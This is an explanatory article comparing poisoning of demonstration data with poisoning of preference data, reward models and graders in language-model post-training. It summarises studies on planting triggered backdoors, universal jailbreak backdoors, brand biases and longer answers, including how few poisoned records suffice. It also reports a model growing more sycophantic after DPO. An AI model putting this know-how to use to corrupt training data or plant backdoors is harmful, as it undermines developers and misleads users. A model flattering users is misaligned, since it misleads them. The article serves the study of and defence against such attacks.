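# Poisoning reward models, graders and preference data compared with poisoning demonstration data

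## What do demonstrations, preferences and graders each teach a model?

In a data poisoning attack, someone plants or alters records in a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wishes. Attackers can do this at several points in the training of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through a shorter series of stages called post-training.

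Post-training uses demonstrations and judgments. Demonstrations pair prompts with example answers, which the model learns to reproduce. Judgments evaluate answers, and can be a person's choice between two answers, an AI judge's score, or a program's check of the result. An attacker can corrupt either kind of data, but false examples and false judgments influence the model through different mechanisms, which affects how much poisoned data an attack needs and what behaviour it can plant.

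### One prompt through the pipeline

A freshly pretrained model given the prompt "Which laptop should a student buy?" may well not answer it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on post-training, points out that one quiz question usually follows another in pretraining text. The most likely continuation of a question can therefore be another question.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes that. Somebody writes a sensible answer about battery life, weight and price, and training raises the probability of that answer by making this loss small:

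$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{SFT}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the example answer, $D_{\text{SFT}}$ the demonstration dataset and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over it. $\theta$ is the model's adjustable weights, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with those weights answers $x$ with $y$. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so each token adds its own term to the loss. A token adds 4.6 if the model gives it a probability of 0.01, but only 0.7 if the probability is 0.5. No term measures whether the answer is good. If a poisoned example recommends an invented brand, Norvel, the model is trained directly to produce the word "Norvel", and the less likely the word was beforehand, the larger its share of the loss.

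For preference data, the SFT model generates two answers to the laptop question, and an annotator marks one as better. Such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, an early and much-copied OpenAI assistant whose annotators ranked four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, so one dishonest ranking can add dozens of false records to the data.

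A reward model then learns to predict the preferences. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual training loss rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, in which the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$L_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim D_{\text{pref}}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+) - r_\phi(x,y^-)\big)\big]$$

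The preference dataset $D_{\text{pref}}$ holds prompts, each with a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$. The reward model, with weights $\phi$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ the score $r_\phi(x,y)$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a gap in scores into a probability, so a gap of 0 gives 0.5 and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. Suppose the reward model already scores the honest laptop answer 2 points above the Norvel advertisement. An honest label then gives a loss of 0.13, while a flipped label gives a loss of 2.13 and pushes the two scores towards each other. So far, training has changed only the reward model, not the assistant.

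The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) proper. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give its standard objective, which in slightly adapted notation reads:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

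$D$ is now a set of prompts without answers. The expression $y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ means that the current model writes the answer, which is what "on-policy" means. The second term is the KL penalty. It compares the current model with a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model, by averaging the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two give to an answer. An answer that is ten times as likely under the current model as under the reference model is penalized by $2.3\beta$, so $\beta$ sets how strongly drift is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty on the grounds that a reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it saw in training, and that without the penalty the model being trained can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

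The same paper derives the optimal solution to this objective, in which the model gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}$, its starting probability times a factor that grows with its score. Suppose the corrupted reward model scores Norvel answers one point higher than equally good rivals, and $\beta$ is 0.3, the value that Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) used for this stage in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. The odds of a Norvel answer then rise about 28-fold. This creates a large bias if the SFT model recommended Norvel once for every hundred other answers, but almost nobody will notice if it did so once in a million. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero. Actual training only approaches this optimum, and the model has to produce an answer before the reward model can score it.

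Most early RLHF work used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this stage. PPO needs a second learned network to estimate how well an answer should score. Many newer pipelines use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which doesn't need this network. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If two answers out of eight earn 1 point and the others 0, the average is 0.25, so training makes the two more likely with a weight of 0.75 and the six less likely with a weight of 0.25 each. If all eight answers earn the same reward, the rewards don't change the model.

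### Shorter routes from a judgment to the model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, skips both the reward model and the fresh sampling. For each stored pair, it raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring each against the reference model. Whoever wrote the answers in those pairs therefore contributes text as well as a ranking.

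Best-of-N training keeps the reward model but replaces reinforcement learning with repeated SFT. The model writes N answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, and that answer becomes a new demonstration. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) ran three such rounds with 32 answers per prompt.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward model with a verification function. *Tulu 3* (2024), which named the method, kept the RLHF objective but gave a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives a form in which $r$ is 0 or 1 and the KL penalty remains. A program can check a sum against a stored answer or run tests on a piece of code, but it can't check the laptop question this way.

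Current pipelines combine these methods, and people write less and less of the training data. InstructGPT's SFT set had about 13,000 prompts, its reward-model set 33,000 and its PPO set 31,000, the last with no human labels. Some 40 contractors produced the demonstrations and rankings. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an openly documented model family, describes about 2.27 million demonstrations, 200,000 preference pairs and roughly 105,000 reinforcement prompts for its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Other language models wrote most of the demonstrated reasoning. For the preference pairs, a large model wrote each preferred answer and a much smaller one wrote each rejected answer. The developers assumed that the large model's answer was better, and nobody compared the two. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) explains that another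 part of the Olmo 3 preference data does use a judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In the reinforcement stage, rule-based checkers grade mathematics and instruction-following, test cases grade code, and an AI judge grades open-ended chat. The Olmo 3 developers also dropped the KL penalty, and they describe doing so as common practice. Without the penalty, the 28-fold limit in the laptop example no longer holds, though the model must still produce an answer before a grader can reward it.

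The Olmo 3 team also compared training on examples with training on preferences. Further SFT on the large model's answers lowered the average benchmark score of an intermediate version of Olmo 3 from 70.3 to 64.5. Using DPO instead, with each of the same answers paired with a worse one, raised the score to 72.9. SFT moves the model towards the example text even if the model already writes better ones, whereas DPO moves it towards whatever distinguishes the preferred text from the rejected one, which can help even when neither is worth copying.

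### Four kinds of access

Companies that retrain models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes have tended to regard those votes as low-risk, since one person's votes should have little effect among everyone else's. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with an attacker who has the same access as an ordinary user. The attacker chooses the prompt and the vote, but the model always writes the answer, so the attacker can put a sentence into the training data only by first getting the model to write it.

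Annotators have more influence. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes a malicious annotator who writes prompts, sees two answers from the model and labels the more harmful one as better. During reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers and the reward model scores them, and the annotator can do neither. The scenario also assumes that the developer reuses the annotator's prompts at this stage. If the same contractors also write demonstrations, as InstructGPT's did, one dishonest worker can poison both the demonstrations and the preference data.

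A data supplier publishes or sells whole datasets and can write the prompt, both answers and the label in every record. Baumgärtner and colleagues studied this case because developers often save money by training on public preference data. Their pipeline also used the preferred answers as SFT demonstrations, so a poisoned record gave the reward model a false ranking and gave the assistant a poisoned answer to imitate. Rando and Tramèr also included their poisoned pairs in SFT, for simplicity, though they report that the attack works with a clean SFT stage. Results reported as "preference poisoning" can therefore include the effects of demonstration poisoning, and a fair comparison has to separate the two.

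Data suppliers can also poison RLVR. As Sanderson and colleagues note, GRPO with rule-based rewards is robust to preference poisoning by construction because it uses no preference labels. But it still uses prompts and reference answers. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor by adding records of prompts and reference answers, without changing the checking program.

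The fourth kind of access belongs to the insider, someone with legitimate control over a developer's data, graders or training settings. An insider might be able to rewrite the grader itself, which attackers cannot do in any of the attack studies named so far. *Olmo 3* describes many ordinary decisions that such a person could make, such as which examples the filters drop, how much of each dataset goes into the mix, what instructions the AI judge receives, and which of several trained versions goes forward. The team made that last choice partly by asking the candidate models informal "vibe-test" questions.

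Both outsiders and insiders may get several chances to poison a model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that production pipelines rarely run once from start to finish; developers keep updating the preference data and the reward models. Poison can enter in any of these rounds, and a later clean round may also weaken it.

### Backdoors, biases and the measure of success

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen cue, called the trigger. A backdoored assistant would recommend a sensible laptop to nearly everybody and a Norvel to anyone whose question contained the trigger. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find the backdoor, because testers do not know the trigger. A universal backdoor also works on prompts and topics that the poisoned data never touched. Rando and Tramèr aimed for one that would elicit harmful answers to any request,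 a much harder goal than a backdoor for one brand or topic.

An untriggered bias needs no cue. Baumgärtner and colleagues, for example, wanted their model to mention a chosen company or group, favourably or unfavourably, in answer to everyday prompts. Such a bias reaches every user, and any of them may notice it. It is also harder to attribute to an attacker, because training produces biases even without one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model more than doubled its rate of sycophantic agreement (agreeing with the user for the sake of it) after its DPO stage, although nobody had planted that bias.

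Poisoning is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which the planted behaviour appears. Sanderson and colleagues report it as the share of triggered harmful requests that the model complies with. Guo and colleagues also report a raw share, but one of their models, Mistral-7B-Instruct, already gave harmful answers to 24.6% of the triggered prompts before any poisoning, which shows why a baseline is needed. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), a set of standard tests for preference poisoning, subtracts the baseline. If a clean model mentions a brand in 2% of its answers and the poisoned model does so in 40% when the trigger is present, the attack success is 38 points. *PoisonBench* also includes a stealthiness score, which falls as the poisoned model's behaviour without the trigger departs from the clean model's.

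Other studies use different measures. Baumgärtner and colleagues had the model write several answers to each test prompt and looked at the top-ranked one, so their percentages describe the model and its scorer together. Rando and Tramèr used a clean reward model to score the finished assistant's answers to 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and compared the two distributions of scores. They don't report a success rate for the assistant. The same percentage in two papers may therefore describe quite different degrees of control.

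### The same poison, several percentages

The amount of poison is even harder to compare, because a percentage depends on which examples are counted in the total. In one setting, Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 2% of the 4,500 SFT examples in which the model refuses a harmful request, or 90 examples. Those 90 were 0.37% of the complete SFT set of 24,500. They would be 0.004% of Olmo 3's 2.27 million demonstrations, and an attacker who wanted to poison 2% of that set would have to place about 45,000 examples.

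Baumgärtner and colleagues provide an even clearer example, because one attack on one dataset yields two figures. One of their datasets, SHP, comes from Reddit and has about nine preference pairs per prompt, but SFT used only the best reply to each prompt. The attack looks five times as large when measured by demonstrations as when measured by pairs. On HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic, it looks larger when measured by pairs.

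| Attack | Poisoned records | Share of one total | Share of another total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanderson and colleagues, SFT stage | 90 demonstrations | 2% of 4,500 refusal examples | 0.37% of 24,500 demonstrations |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, SHP | 3,500 pairs; 2,000 demonstrations | 1% of 349,000 preference pairs | 5.1% of 39,000 demonstrations |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, HH-RLHF | 2,000 pairs; 1,000 demonstrations | 4.6% of 44,000 preference pairs | 2.3% of 44,000 demonstrations |
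| Rando and Tramèr, smallest dose | 212 pairs | 0.5% of about 42,500 harmlessness pairs | about 0.25% of harmlessness and helpfulness pairs together |
| Guo and colleagues | 200 prompts | 2.5% of 8,000 mathematics prompts | 1.5% of 13,000 science prompts |

Differences in how the poisoning ratio is defined add a smaller discrepancy. Hillel and colleagues define it as the number of poisoned records divided by the number of ordinary ones, so 100 poisoned records added to 1,000 ordinary ones give a ratio of 10%, although they make up 9.1% of the full dataset.

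Choosing the right total would be easy if researchers knew whether an attack depends on the share of poisoned records or on their number. A larger dataset protects the developer if the share matters, but if the number matters, the attacker needs no more poisoned records and the developer has more data to search. Guo and colleagues report that 200 poisoned records sufficed regardless of the size of the dataset, although the training sets in their main experiments ran only from 8,000 to 13,000 prompts. Rando and Tramèr found some evidence that the share matters in RLHF. Two passes over data with 3% poison had a weaker effect than one pass over data with 5%, even though the two passes showed the model more poisoned prompts in total.

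## How little poisoned demonstration data is enough?

In experiments since 2023, between two and a few hundred poisoned demonstrations were enough to change how a fine-tuned model behaved. The number of poisoned demonstrations seems to matter much more than their share of the dataset. These results are hard to compare with those of attacks on preference data, because many of the demonstration attacks aimed at much narrower behaviour than a universal backdoor.

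### The attacks of 2023

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, tried to make a model treat any text that mentioned a chosen name as positive. They fine-tuned Tk-Instruct, a family of instruction-following models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters, on ten sentiment and toxicity datasets of about 500 examples each, and poisoned five of them. They then tested the models on negative texts containing the name, taken from thirteen classification tasks that were not in the training data. With 100 mislabelled examples, such as hostile reviews marked as positive, making up about 2% of the training set, the 3-billion-parameter model called 92.8% of these texts positive. With 100 correctly labelled poisoned examples, which a human checker would have no reason to reject, the rate was 55.6%, and with 400 it was 77.6%.

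Their second attack aimed to break the model on any task whenever the name appeared, and it worked much better when the poisoned examples were spread over more tasks. When Wan and colleagues put 756 poisoned examples into only two training tasks, scores on unseen tasks fell by 10.6 points, hardly more than the 8.1 points that an unpoisoned model lost when the name appeared. When they spread the same number of examples over 36 tasks, scores fell by 43 to 46 points.

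Shu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used no trigger in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*. They tried to make an assistant either mention a fast-food brand in everyday answers or refuse harmless requests with plausible excuses. They replaced 1% to 10% of the answers in a set of 52,000 demonstrations (520 to 5,200 examples) and fine-tuned models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They tested the models on prompts from a different dataset, written by people rather than by a model. The share of answers naming the brand rose with the fraction of poisoned examples, while the answers stayed about as fluent as a clean model's. Poisoned answers worked better when another AI model had written them around the brand than when the brand was inserted into ordinary answers.

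### Why imitation is so efficient

The SFT loss, which is largest for unlikely words, accounts for much of this. Before a language model assigns probabilities, it gives each possible next token a raw score, $z$. For a token $t$ in a demonstration, the loss pushes that score upwards with a strength of

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t} = 1 - p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the model currently gives the token. If $p_t$ is 0.9, the push is only 0.1, but for a word as unlikely as "Norvel" it is almost 1 from the first example. The model never has to come up with the word itself, and each repetition of the word in the answer adds a further push.

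In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this account. They added ten poisoned examples to 1,000 ordinary ones and fine-tuned 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Each poisoned example was a request for a poem, with an answer that included a chosen year, place, animal or person. Averaged over all the variants they tried, 38.8% of the models' new poems contained the planted item, and 11 of the 12 models passed 70% in their most vulnerable variant. When the goal was to plant a fixed word, using it five times in each poisoned answer instead of once raised the average from 26.0% to 57.7%. Training the models to predict the users' instructions as well as the answers spread the loss over more text and cut average success from 38.6% to 17.7% in the three models compared, which makes it an easy partial defence.

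Models can also pick up a rule from a few examples. In one variant, the ten poisoned answers mentioned seven different years, and the fine-tuned models used 39 different years on average. With people's names, the models mostly repeated two or three they had seen instead of generalizing.

How unlikely the planted words were beforehand may still affect how easily they can be planted, but the evidence conflicts. Sun and colleagues found that words common in pretraining text were easier to plant. But Shu and colleagues got their strongest effect from an invented brand, and Wan and colleagues turned an insulting phrase into a positive cue. The *PoisonForge* comparison used only four fixed keywords, each of a different kind, so it can't separate the effect of a word's frequency from that of its type.

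### A fixed number or a fixed share?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this most directly in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

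Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to the subject here. Souly and colleagues took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that already refused harmful requests, and tried to make it comply whenever a trigger was present. Each training set mixed ordinary demonstrations, harmful questions with refusals, and triggered harmful questions with harmful answers. The sets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the model went through each set once. Success on held-out questions depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples, and the model kept refusing when the trigger was absent. For $k$ poisoned examples in a set of $n$, the results roughly follow

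$$\text{success rate} \approx 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. The poisoned fraction drops from 3% to 0.03%, but the attacker needs only about four more examples.

GPT-3.5-turbo, which the researchers trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, showed the same pattern but needed more poisoned examples. They also trained it to answer in German after a trigger, and that attack passed 80% success with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The formula fitted to these runs gives a threshold of 32 to 37, so the formulas are more reliable for the shape of the trend than for exact counts.

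The harmful-compliance result is limited because Souly and colleagues always used exactly as many refusals as poisoned examples, so only the harmless data grew with the dataset. A real safety dataset could contain thousands of refusals, which might counteract the poison. Sanderson and colleagues' results partly address this concern. Their 90 poisoned examples gave over 90% success before any later training, even though clean refusals outnumbered them 49 to 1. This makes some sense, because a refusal without the trigger doesn't contradict the backdoor, and may even help the model learn to comply only when the trigger is present.

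Clean data does weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues further trained their German-answering GPT-3.5-turbo models on German questions with English answers, and 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%. The order of the data also mattered. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, enough harmless data afterwards reduced the success rate almost to zero.

The number of poisoned examples may matter because developers usually update a model's parameters after each small batch of examples. In a batch of 32, a poisoned example has a thirty-second of the weight, whether the full dataset holds 1,000 examples or 100,000. More clean data adds more updates but doesn't weaken the ones that contain poison. If the developer instead averaged over the whole dataset before every update, doubling the clean data would nearly halve the poison's weight in each update.

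In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors made of fewer than ten examples. When they doubled the clean data and used the whole dataset for each update, the backdoors' success rate fell to 0%. With the same data but small batches, it still reached as much as 71% in some runs. Ordinary fine-tuning uses small batches, so a developer shouldn't count on clean data to dilute the poison. However, the largest fine-tuning set that Souly and colleagues tested was less than a twentieth the size of Olmo 3's 2.27 million demonstrations, so it is an extrapolation to say that the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant at that scale.

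### Why the counts differ so much

Results vary widely even when the number of poisoned examples is fixed. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse harmless requests, output a destructive command or agree to harmful requests when a trigger was present. They changed only which poisoned examples they used, keeping their number, the model and the clean data constant, and success ranged from 3% to 80%. In their larger runs, with five or nine poisoned examples among 900 to 1,000 clean ones, randomly chosen sets averaged 20% to 34% depending on the target, while the best sets they found reached 58% to 80%. With Kimi-K2.5, an open model with a trillion parameters, two poisoned examples among 200 clean ones gave 16% on average and 72% at best. Most poisoning studies use randomly chosen examples, so their thresholds are for a typical attack, and a careful attacker may need fewer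 examples.

These counts are also so small partly because training repeats the data. The Llama runs in *Pick Your Poison* went through the data 50 or 100 times, so the model saw five poisoned examples up to 500 times in total. The main attack by Wan and colleagues succeeded 21.4% of the time after two passes and 92.8% after ten. A higher learning rate, which makes each update larger, can also reduce the number of poisoned examples needed. Souly and colleagues found that raising it 16-fold cut the number needed for 80% success from 90 to 20 in the German-answering attack.

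In *PoisonForge*, Sun and colleagues report an average poisoning success rate of 43.1% with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights, but only 4.7% when they trained all the weights. They suggest that LoRA concentrates the poison's influence. But their LoRA runs also used a learning rate ten times as high, which could explain much of the gap.

Larger models generally learn more from each example, so they might also learn poisoned behaviour faster. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) on 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained the models for five passes over sets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. The poisoned examples taught the models to answer harmful requests, to express hostility towards one politician or, when the prompt gave a later year, to write insecure code.

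Larger models learned the first two behaviours more strongly (p = 0.001 and p = 0.022 after five passes). They also tended to learn the code backdoor more strongly, but that trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.129). The trend was probably reversed in Google's Gemma 2 family, perhaps because its smallest version was unusually easy to poison.

Other studies give mixed results on model size. Sun and colleagues found no significant relationship with size. Wan and colleagues found that larger models were easier to fool about a name, but their attack meant to break every task lowered the 11-billion-parameter model's score by 25.0 points and the 770-million-parameter model's by 36.9. Bowen and colleagues have the broadest evidence on size, and it supports an average tendency rather than a rule for every model or behaviour.

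### Do these attacks share a target with preference poisoning?

A low count of poisoned demonstrations means little for the comparison if the attacker's goal was easy, such as making a classifier label text about one name as positive. The table lists the main results alongside the closest preference attacks described so far.

| Study | Poisoned demonstrations | Passes over the data | Planted behaviour | Closest preference attack |
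|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 100 in about 5,000 | 10 | Label texts naming one entity as positive | No close match |
| Shu and colleagues | 520 to 5,200 in 52,000 | 3 | Mention a brand, without a trigger | Baumgärtner and colleagues |
| Sun and colleagues | 10 added to 1,000 | 6 | Mention an entity in one kind of task | Baumgärtner and colleagues, loosely |
| Bowen and colleagues | 25 to 100 in 5,000 | 5 | Answer harmful requests, without a trigger | Rando and Tramèr, loosely |
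| Souly and colleagues | Tens, in 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | Answer harmful requests after a trigger | Rando and Tramèr |
| Muhamed and colleagues | 5 added to 1,000 | 100 | Agree to harmful requests after a trigger | Rando and Tramèr, loosely |

The brand attack by Shu and colleagues has nearly the same goal as the one by Baumgärtner and colleagues. But Baumgärtner and colleagues trained on poisoned demonstrations as well as poisoned preferences, so comparing the two attacks doesn't isolate the effect of poisoned preferences.

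Triggered compliance with harmful requests allows a better comparison. Souly and colleagues, Sanderson and colleagues, and Rando and Tramèr all tried to produce it, and Rando and Tramèr also compared their preference attack with poisoning SFT alone. The match isn't perfect. Souly and colleagues kept their test questions separate from the training questions, but both sets came from the same benchmark, so the experiment is less informative about kinds of harm that the benchmark leaves out. *Pick Your Poison* is weaker evidence on this target because it counted any answer containing a set phrase of agreement as a success, whether or not harmful help followed.

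Still, narrow goals can't fully explain the low counts. Making Llama answer harmful requests took tens of poisoned demonstrations, fewer than the 100 that Wan and colleagues used to change how a model classified texts about a single name.

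## How much preference data must be poisoned when a reward model is used?

When a developer uses a reward model, poisoned preference data must first change the model's scores, and reinforcement learning must then carry that change into the assistant's answers. In the best-known experiment, from 2023, about 200 poisoned pairs were enough to make a reward model favour harmful answers after a trigger, but planting a universal backdoor in the assistant took about 2,100. Attacks with milder goals, such as longer answers or praise for a brand, sometimes grew much stronger during reinforcement learning and sometimes faded.

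### Corrupting the reward model

Rando and Tramèr simulated their dishonest annotator with the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. Anthropic's annotators had written prompts meant to draw out harmful behaviour and marked the less harmful of two answers. The researchers picked records at random, added a trigger to each prompt and swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They then trained reward models built on LLaMA-2, a 2023 model family from Meta, with 7 billion (7B) or 13 billion (13B) parameters. They tested each model on about 2,200 pairs with and without the trigger. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the safer answer got the higher score.

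| Poisoned pairs | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.5% (212) | 74.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| 1% (about 425) | 74.6 | 42.3 | 75.8 | 42.0 |
| 3% (about 1,280) | 74.1 | 38.2 | 76.4 | 29.5 |
| 4% (about 1,700) | 74.0 | 30.4 | 76.0 | 31.4 |
| 5% (about 2,130) | 74.4 | 28.2 | 77.0 | 28.7 |
| 10% (4,253) | 74.1 | 27.2 | 75.2 | 28.4 |

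A completely successful attack would lower accuracy to about 27%, not zero. A clean 7B reward model disagrees with the human labels on about 27% of pairs, and if all its judgments were reversed, it would agree with the labels on only those pairs. Poisoning 212 pairs took the 7B model about two-thirds of the way to a complete reversal, and poisoning 5% of the data took it nearly all the way. Accuracy without the trigger hardly changed, so a developer who tested the reward model on ordinary pairs would have no reason to suspect an attack. All seven triggers that Rando and Tramèr tried gave similar results.

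Poisoned preference data can also easily bias a reward model for or against a company or group. Baumgärtner and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter reward models from FLAN-T5, a Google model family, and tested whether they scored answers praising the target above the answers that people had originally preferred. On HH-RLHF, clean reward models did so for 30.5% of pairs and models trained with 2,000 poisoned pairs did so for 95.2%, while accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 72%. For answers criticising the target, the rate rose from 13.9% to 80.4%. Halving the poison to 1,000 pairs lowered the average across praise and criticism only from 87.8% to 86.2%, though results varied more between targets.

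Some of this effect came from features other than the brand. The promotional answers on HH-RLHF tended to be longer, and a rule that always chose the longer answer would have picked the poisoned one 76.8% of the time. The reward model poisoned to favour Coca-Cola also gave the higher score to 86.4% of the answers in which the researchers replaced Coca-Cola with Pepsi. A few poisoned examples can therefore shift a reward model's scores without the attacker controlling exactly what it learns from them.

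A careful attacker may need fewer pairs than these experiments used. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025), a theoretical paper, shows that a smaller set of flipped labels can often produce the same reward function as a larger one. *SAFER* (2025) cites experiments by Wu and colleagues in which flipping 0.3% of preference labels was enough to manipulate a model.

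### Getting the poison into the assistant

Rando and Tramèr next used their poisoned 7B reward models to train 7B and 13B assistants with one pass of PPO. When up to 4% of the preference pairs were poisoned, the assistants' answers were about as harmless with the trigger as without it. At 5%, a universal backdoor appeared in both sizes of assistant, and at 10% it was stronger. Answers to prompts without the trigger kept their average harmlessness score at every poisoning rate.

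The tenfold difference between 0.5% and 5% somewhat overstates the gap, because 0.5% only partly reversed the reward model. The result at 4% is better evidence, because the 7B reward model was by then more than nine-tenths of the way to a complete reversal, yet the backdoor did not reach the assistant. Accuracy reflects which answer scored higher but not by how much, so it does not show that the margins in favour of harmful answers grew as the researchers added poison.

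Poisoning more of the data also put the trigger in more of the prompts used for reinforcement learning, because the developer in this scenario reuses the annotator's prompts. At 5%, the assistant could earn a high score for a harmful answer on about one prompt in twenty. Because false labels and triggered prompts increased together, the experiment can't show which of them the backdoor depended on. If a developer used new prompts for reinforcement learning, poisoning 5% of the labels might not be enough.

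Rando and Tramèr found two ways to make the attack work with 3% of the pairs poisoned, or about 1,280 pairs. One was to run a second pass of PPO, which gave a weaker backdoor than poisoning 5% did. The other was to poison only conversations about one harmful topic, which gave a high success rate on that topic but had little effect on others.

Making a model give longer answers took a similar share of poisoned data, even though it is a much milder goal. An attacker might want longer answers because providers often charge by the token. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, studied an attacker who can read the whole preference dataset and swap labels but can't write any text. Their method, RankPoison, chooses which labels to swap so that the reward model scores longer answers higher while the assistant stays safe. They started from a LLaMA-7B model that had been through supervised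 fine-tuning on clean data, and used the harmlessness labels of PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of about 330,000 preference pairs.

When RankPoison swapped 5% of the labels, or roughly 16,500, the average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens, and the poisoned model's answer was longer than the clean model's on 73.1% of test prompts. Swapping the same number of labels at random among suitable pairs produced longer answers on 57.1% of prompts. Random swapping also raised the share of harmful answers from 7.4% to 13.7%, while RankPoison raised it to 9.9%. With 1% of the labels swapped, neither method lengthened the answers, and RankPoison needed at least 3% to do so.

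Wang and colleagues used the same method to make the assistant use exclamation marks. When they swapped 5% of the labels to favour answers with exclamation marks, 76.3% of the assistant's answers contained them, up from 1.7%. The length attack also worked on a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model and with the HH-RLHF dataset, but on OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, only 50.2% of answers were longer than the clean model's. Removing the 5% of training pairs with the highest loss weakened the original attack only slightly, from 73.1% to 65.3%, and raised the share of harmful answers to 12.0%.

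### Why the reward model is a poor guide to the assistant

The reward model's test results can make an attack look weaker or stronger than it is. In the main RankPoison experiment, the clean reward model scored the longer answer higher in 41.5% of test pairs, and the poisoned one did so in 50.2%. The poison had only removed a mild preference for short answers, but the assistant's answers grew by more than a third. Wang and colleagues also compared three lengths of reward model training. A single pass produced the strongest preference for length on the test pairs, but the assistant trained with that reward model wrote shorter answers than the assistants trained with the other two.

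A triggered version of the attack also lengthened answers to prompts that lacked the trigger. Wang and colleagues used a common way of opening a question as the trigger, and the reward model learned to favour longer answers almost only when the trigger was present. Without it, the share of pairs in which the longer answer scored higher rose only from 43.6% to 44.3%. The assistant's untriggered answers still grew from an average of 62 tokens to 71, while its triggered answers grew from 65 to 81. A developer who examined only the reward model would have missed most of this side effect.

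Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, report a similar mismatch for an attacker who runs the training software. Their hypothetical platform flips labels on pairs containing hate speech when a customer tries to train a less toxic model. About a quarter of their 6,192 pairs contained hate speech, and flipping a quarter of those (about 390 pairs, or 6% of the dataset) lowered one reward model's overall accuracy only from 65.7% to 63.7%. The assistants' answers still shifted noticeably, as measured by a clean reward model. This is weak evidence of how much poison a current model would need, because the assistants were versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model, with fewer than a billion parameters, and the shift didn't grow steadily with the number of flipped labels.

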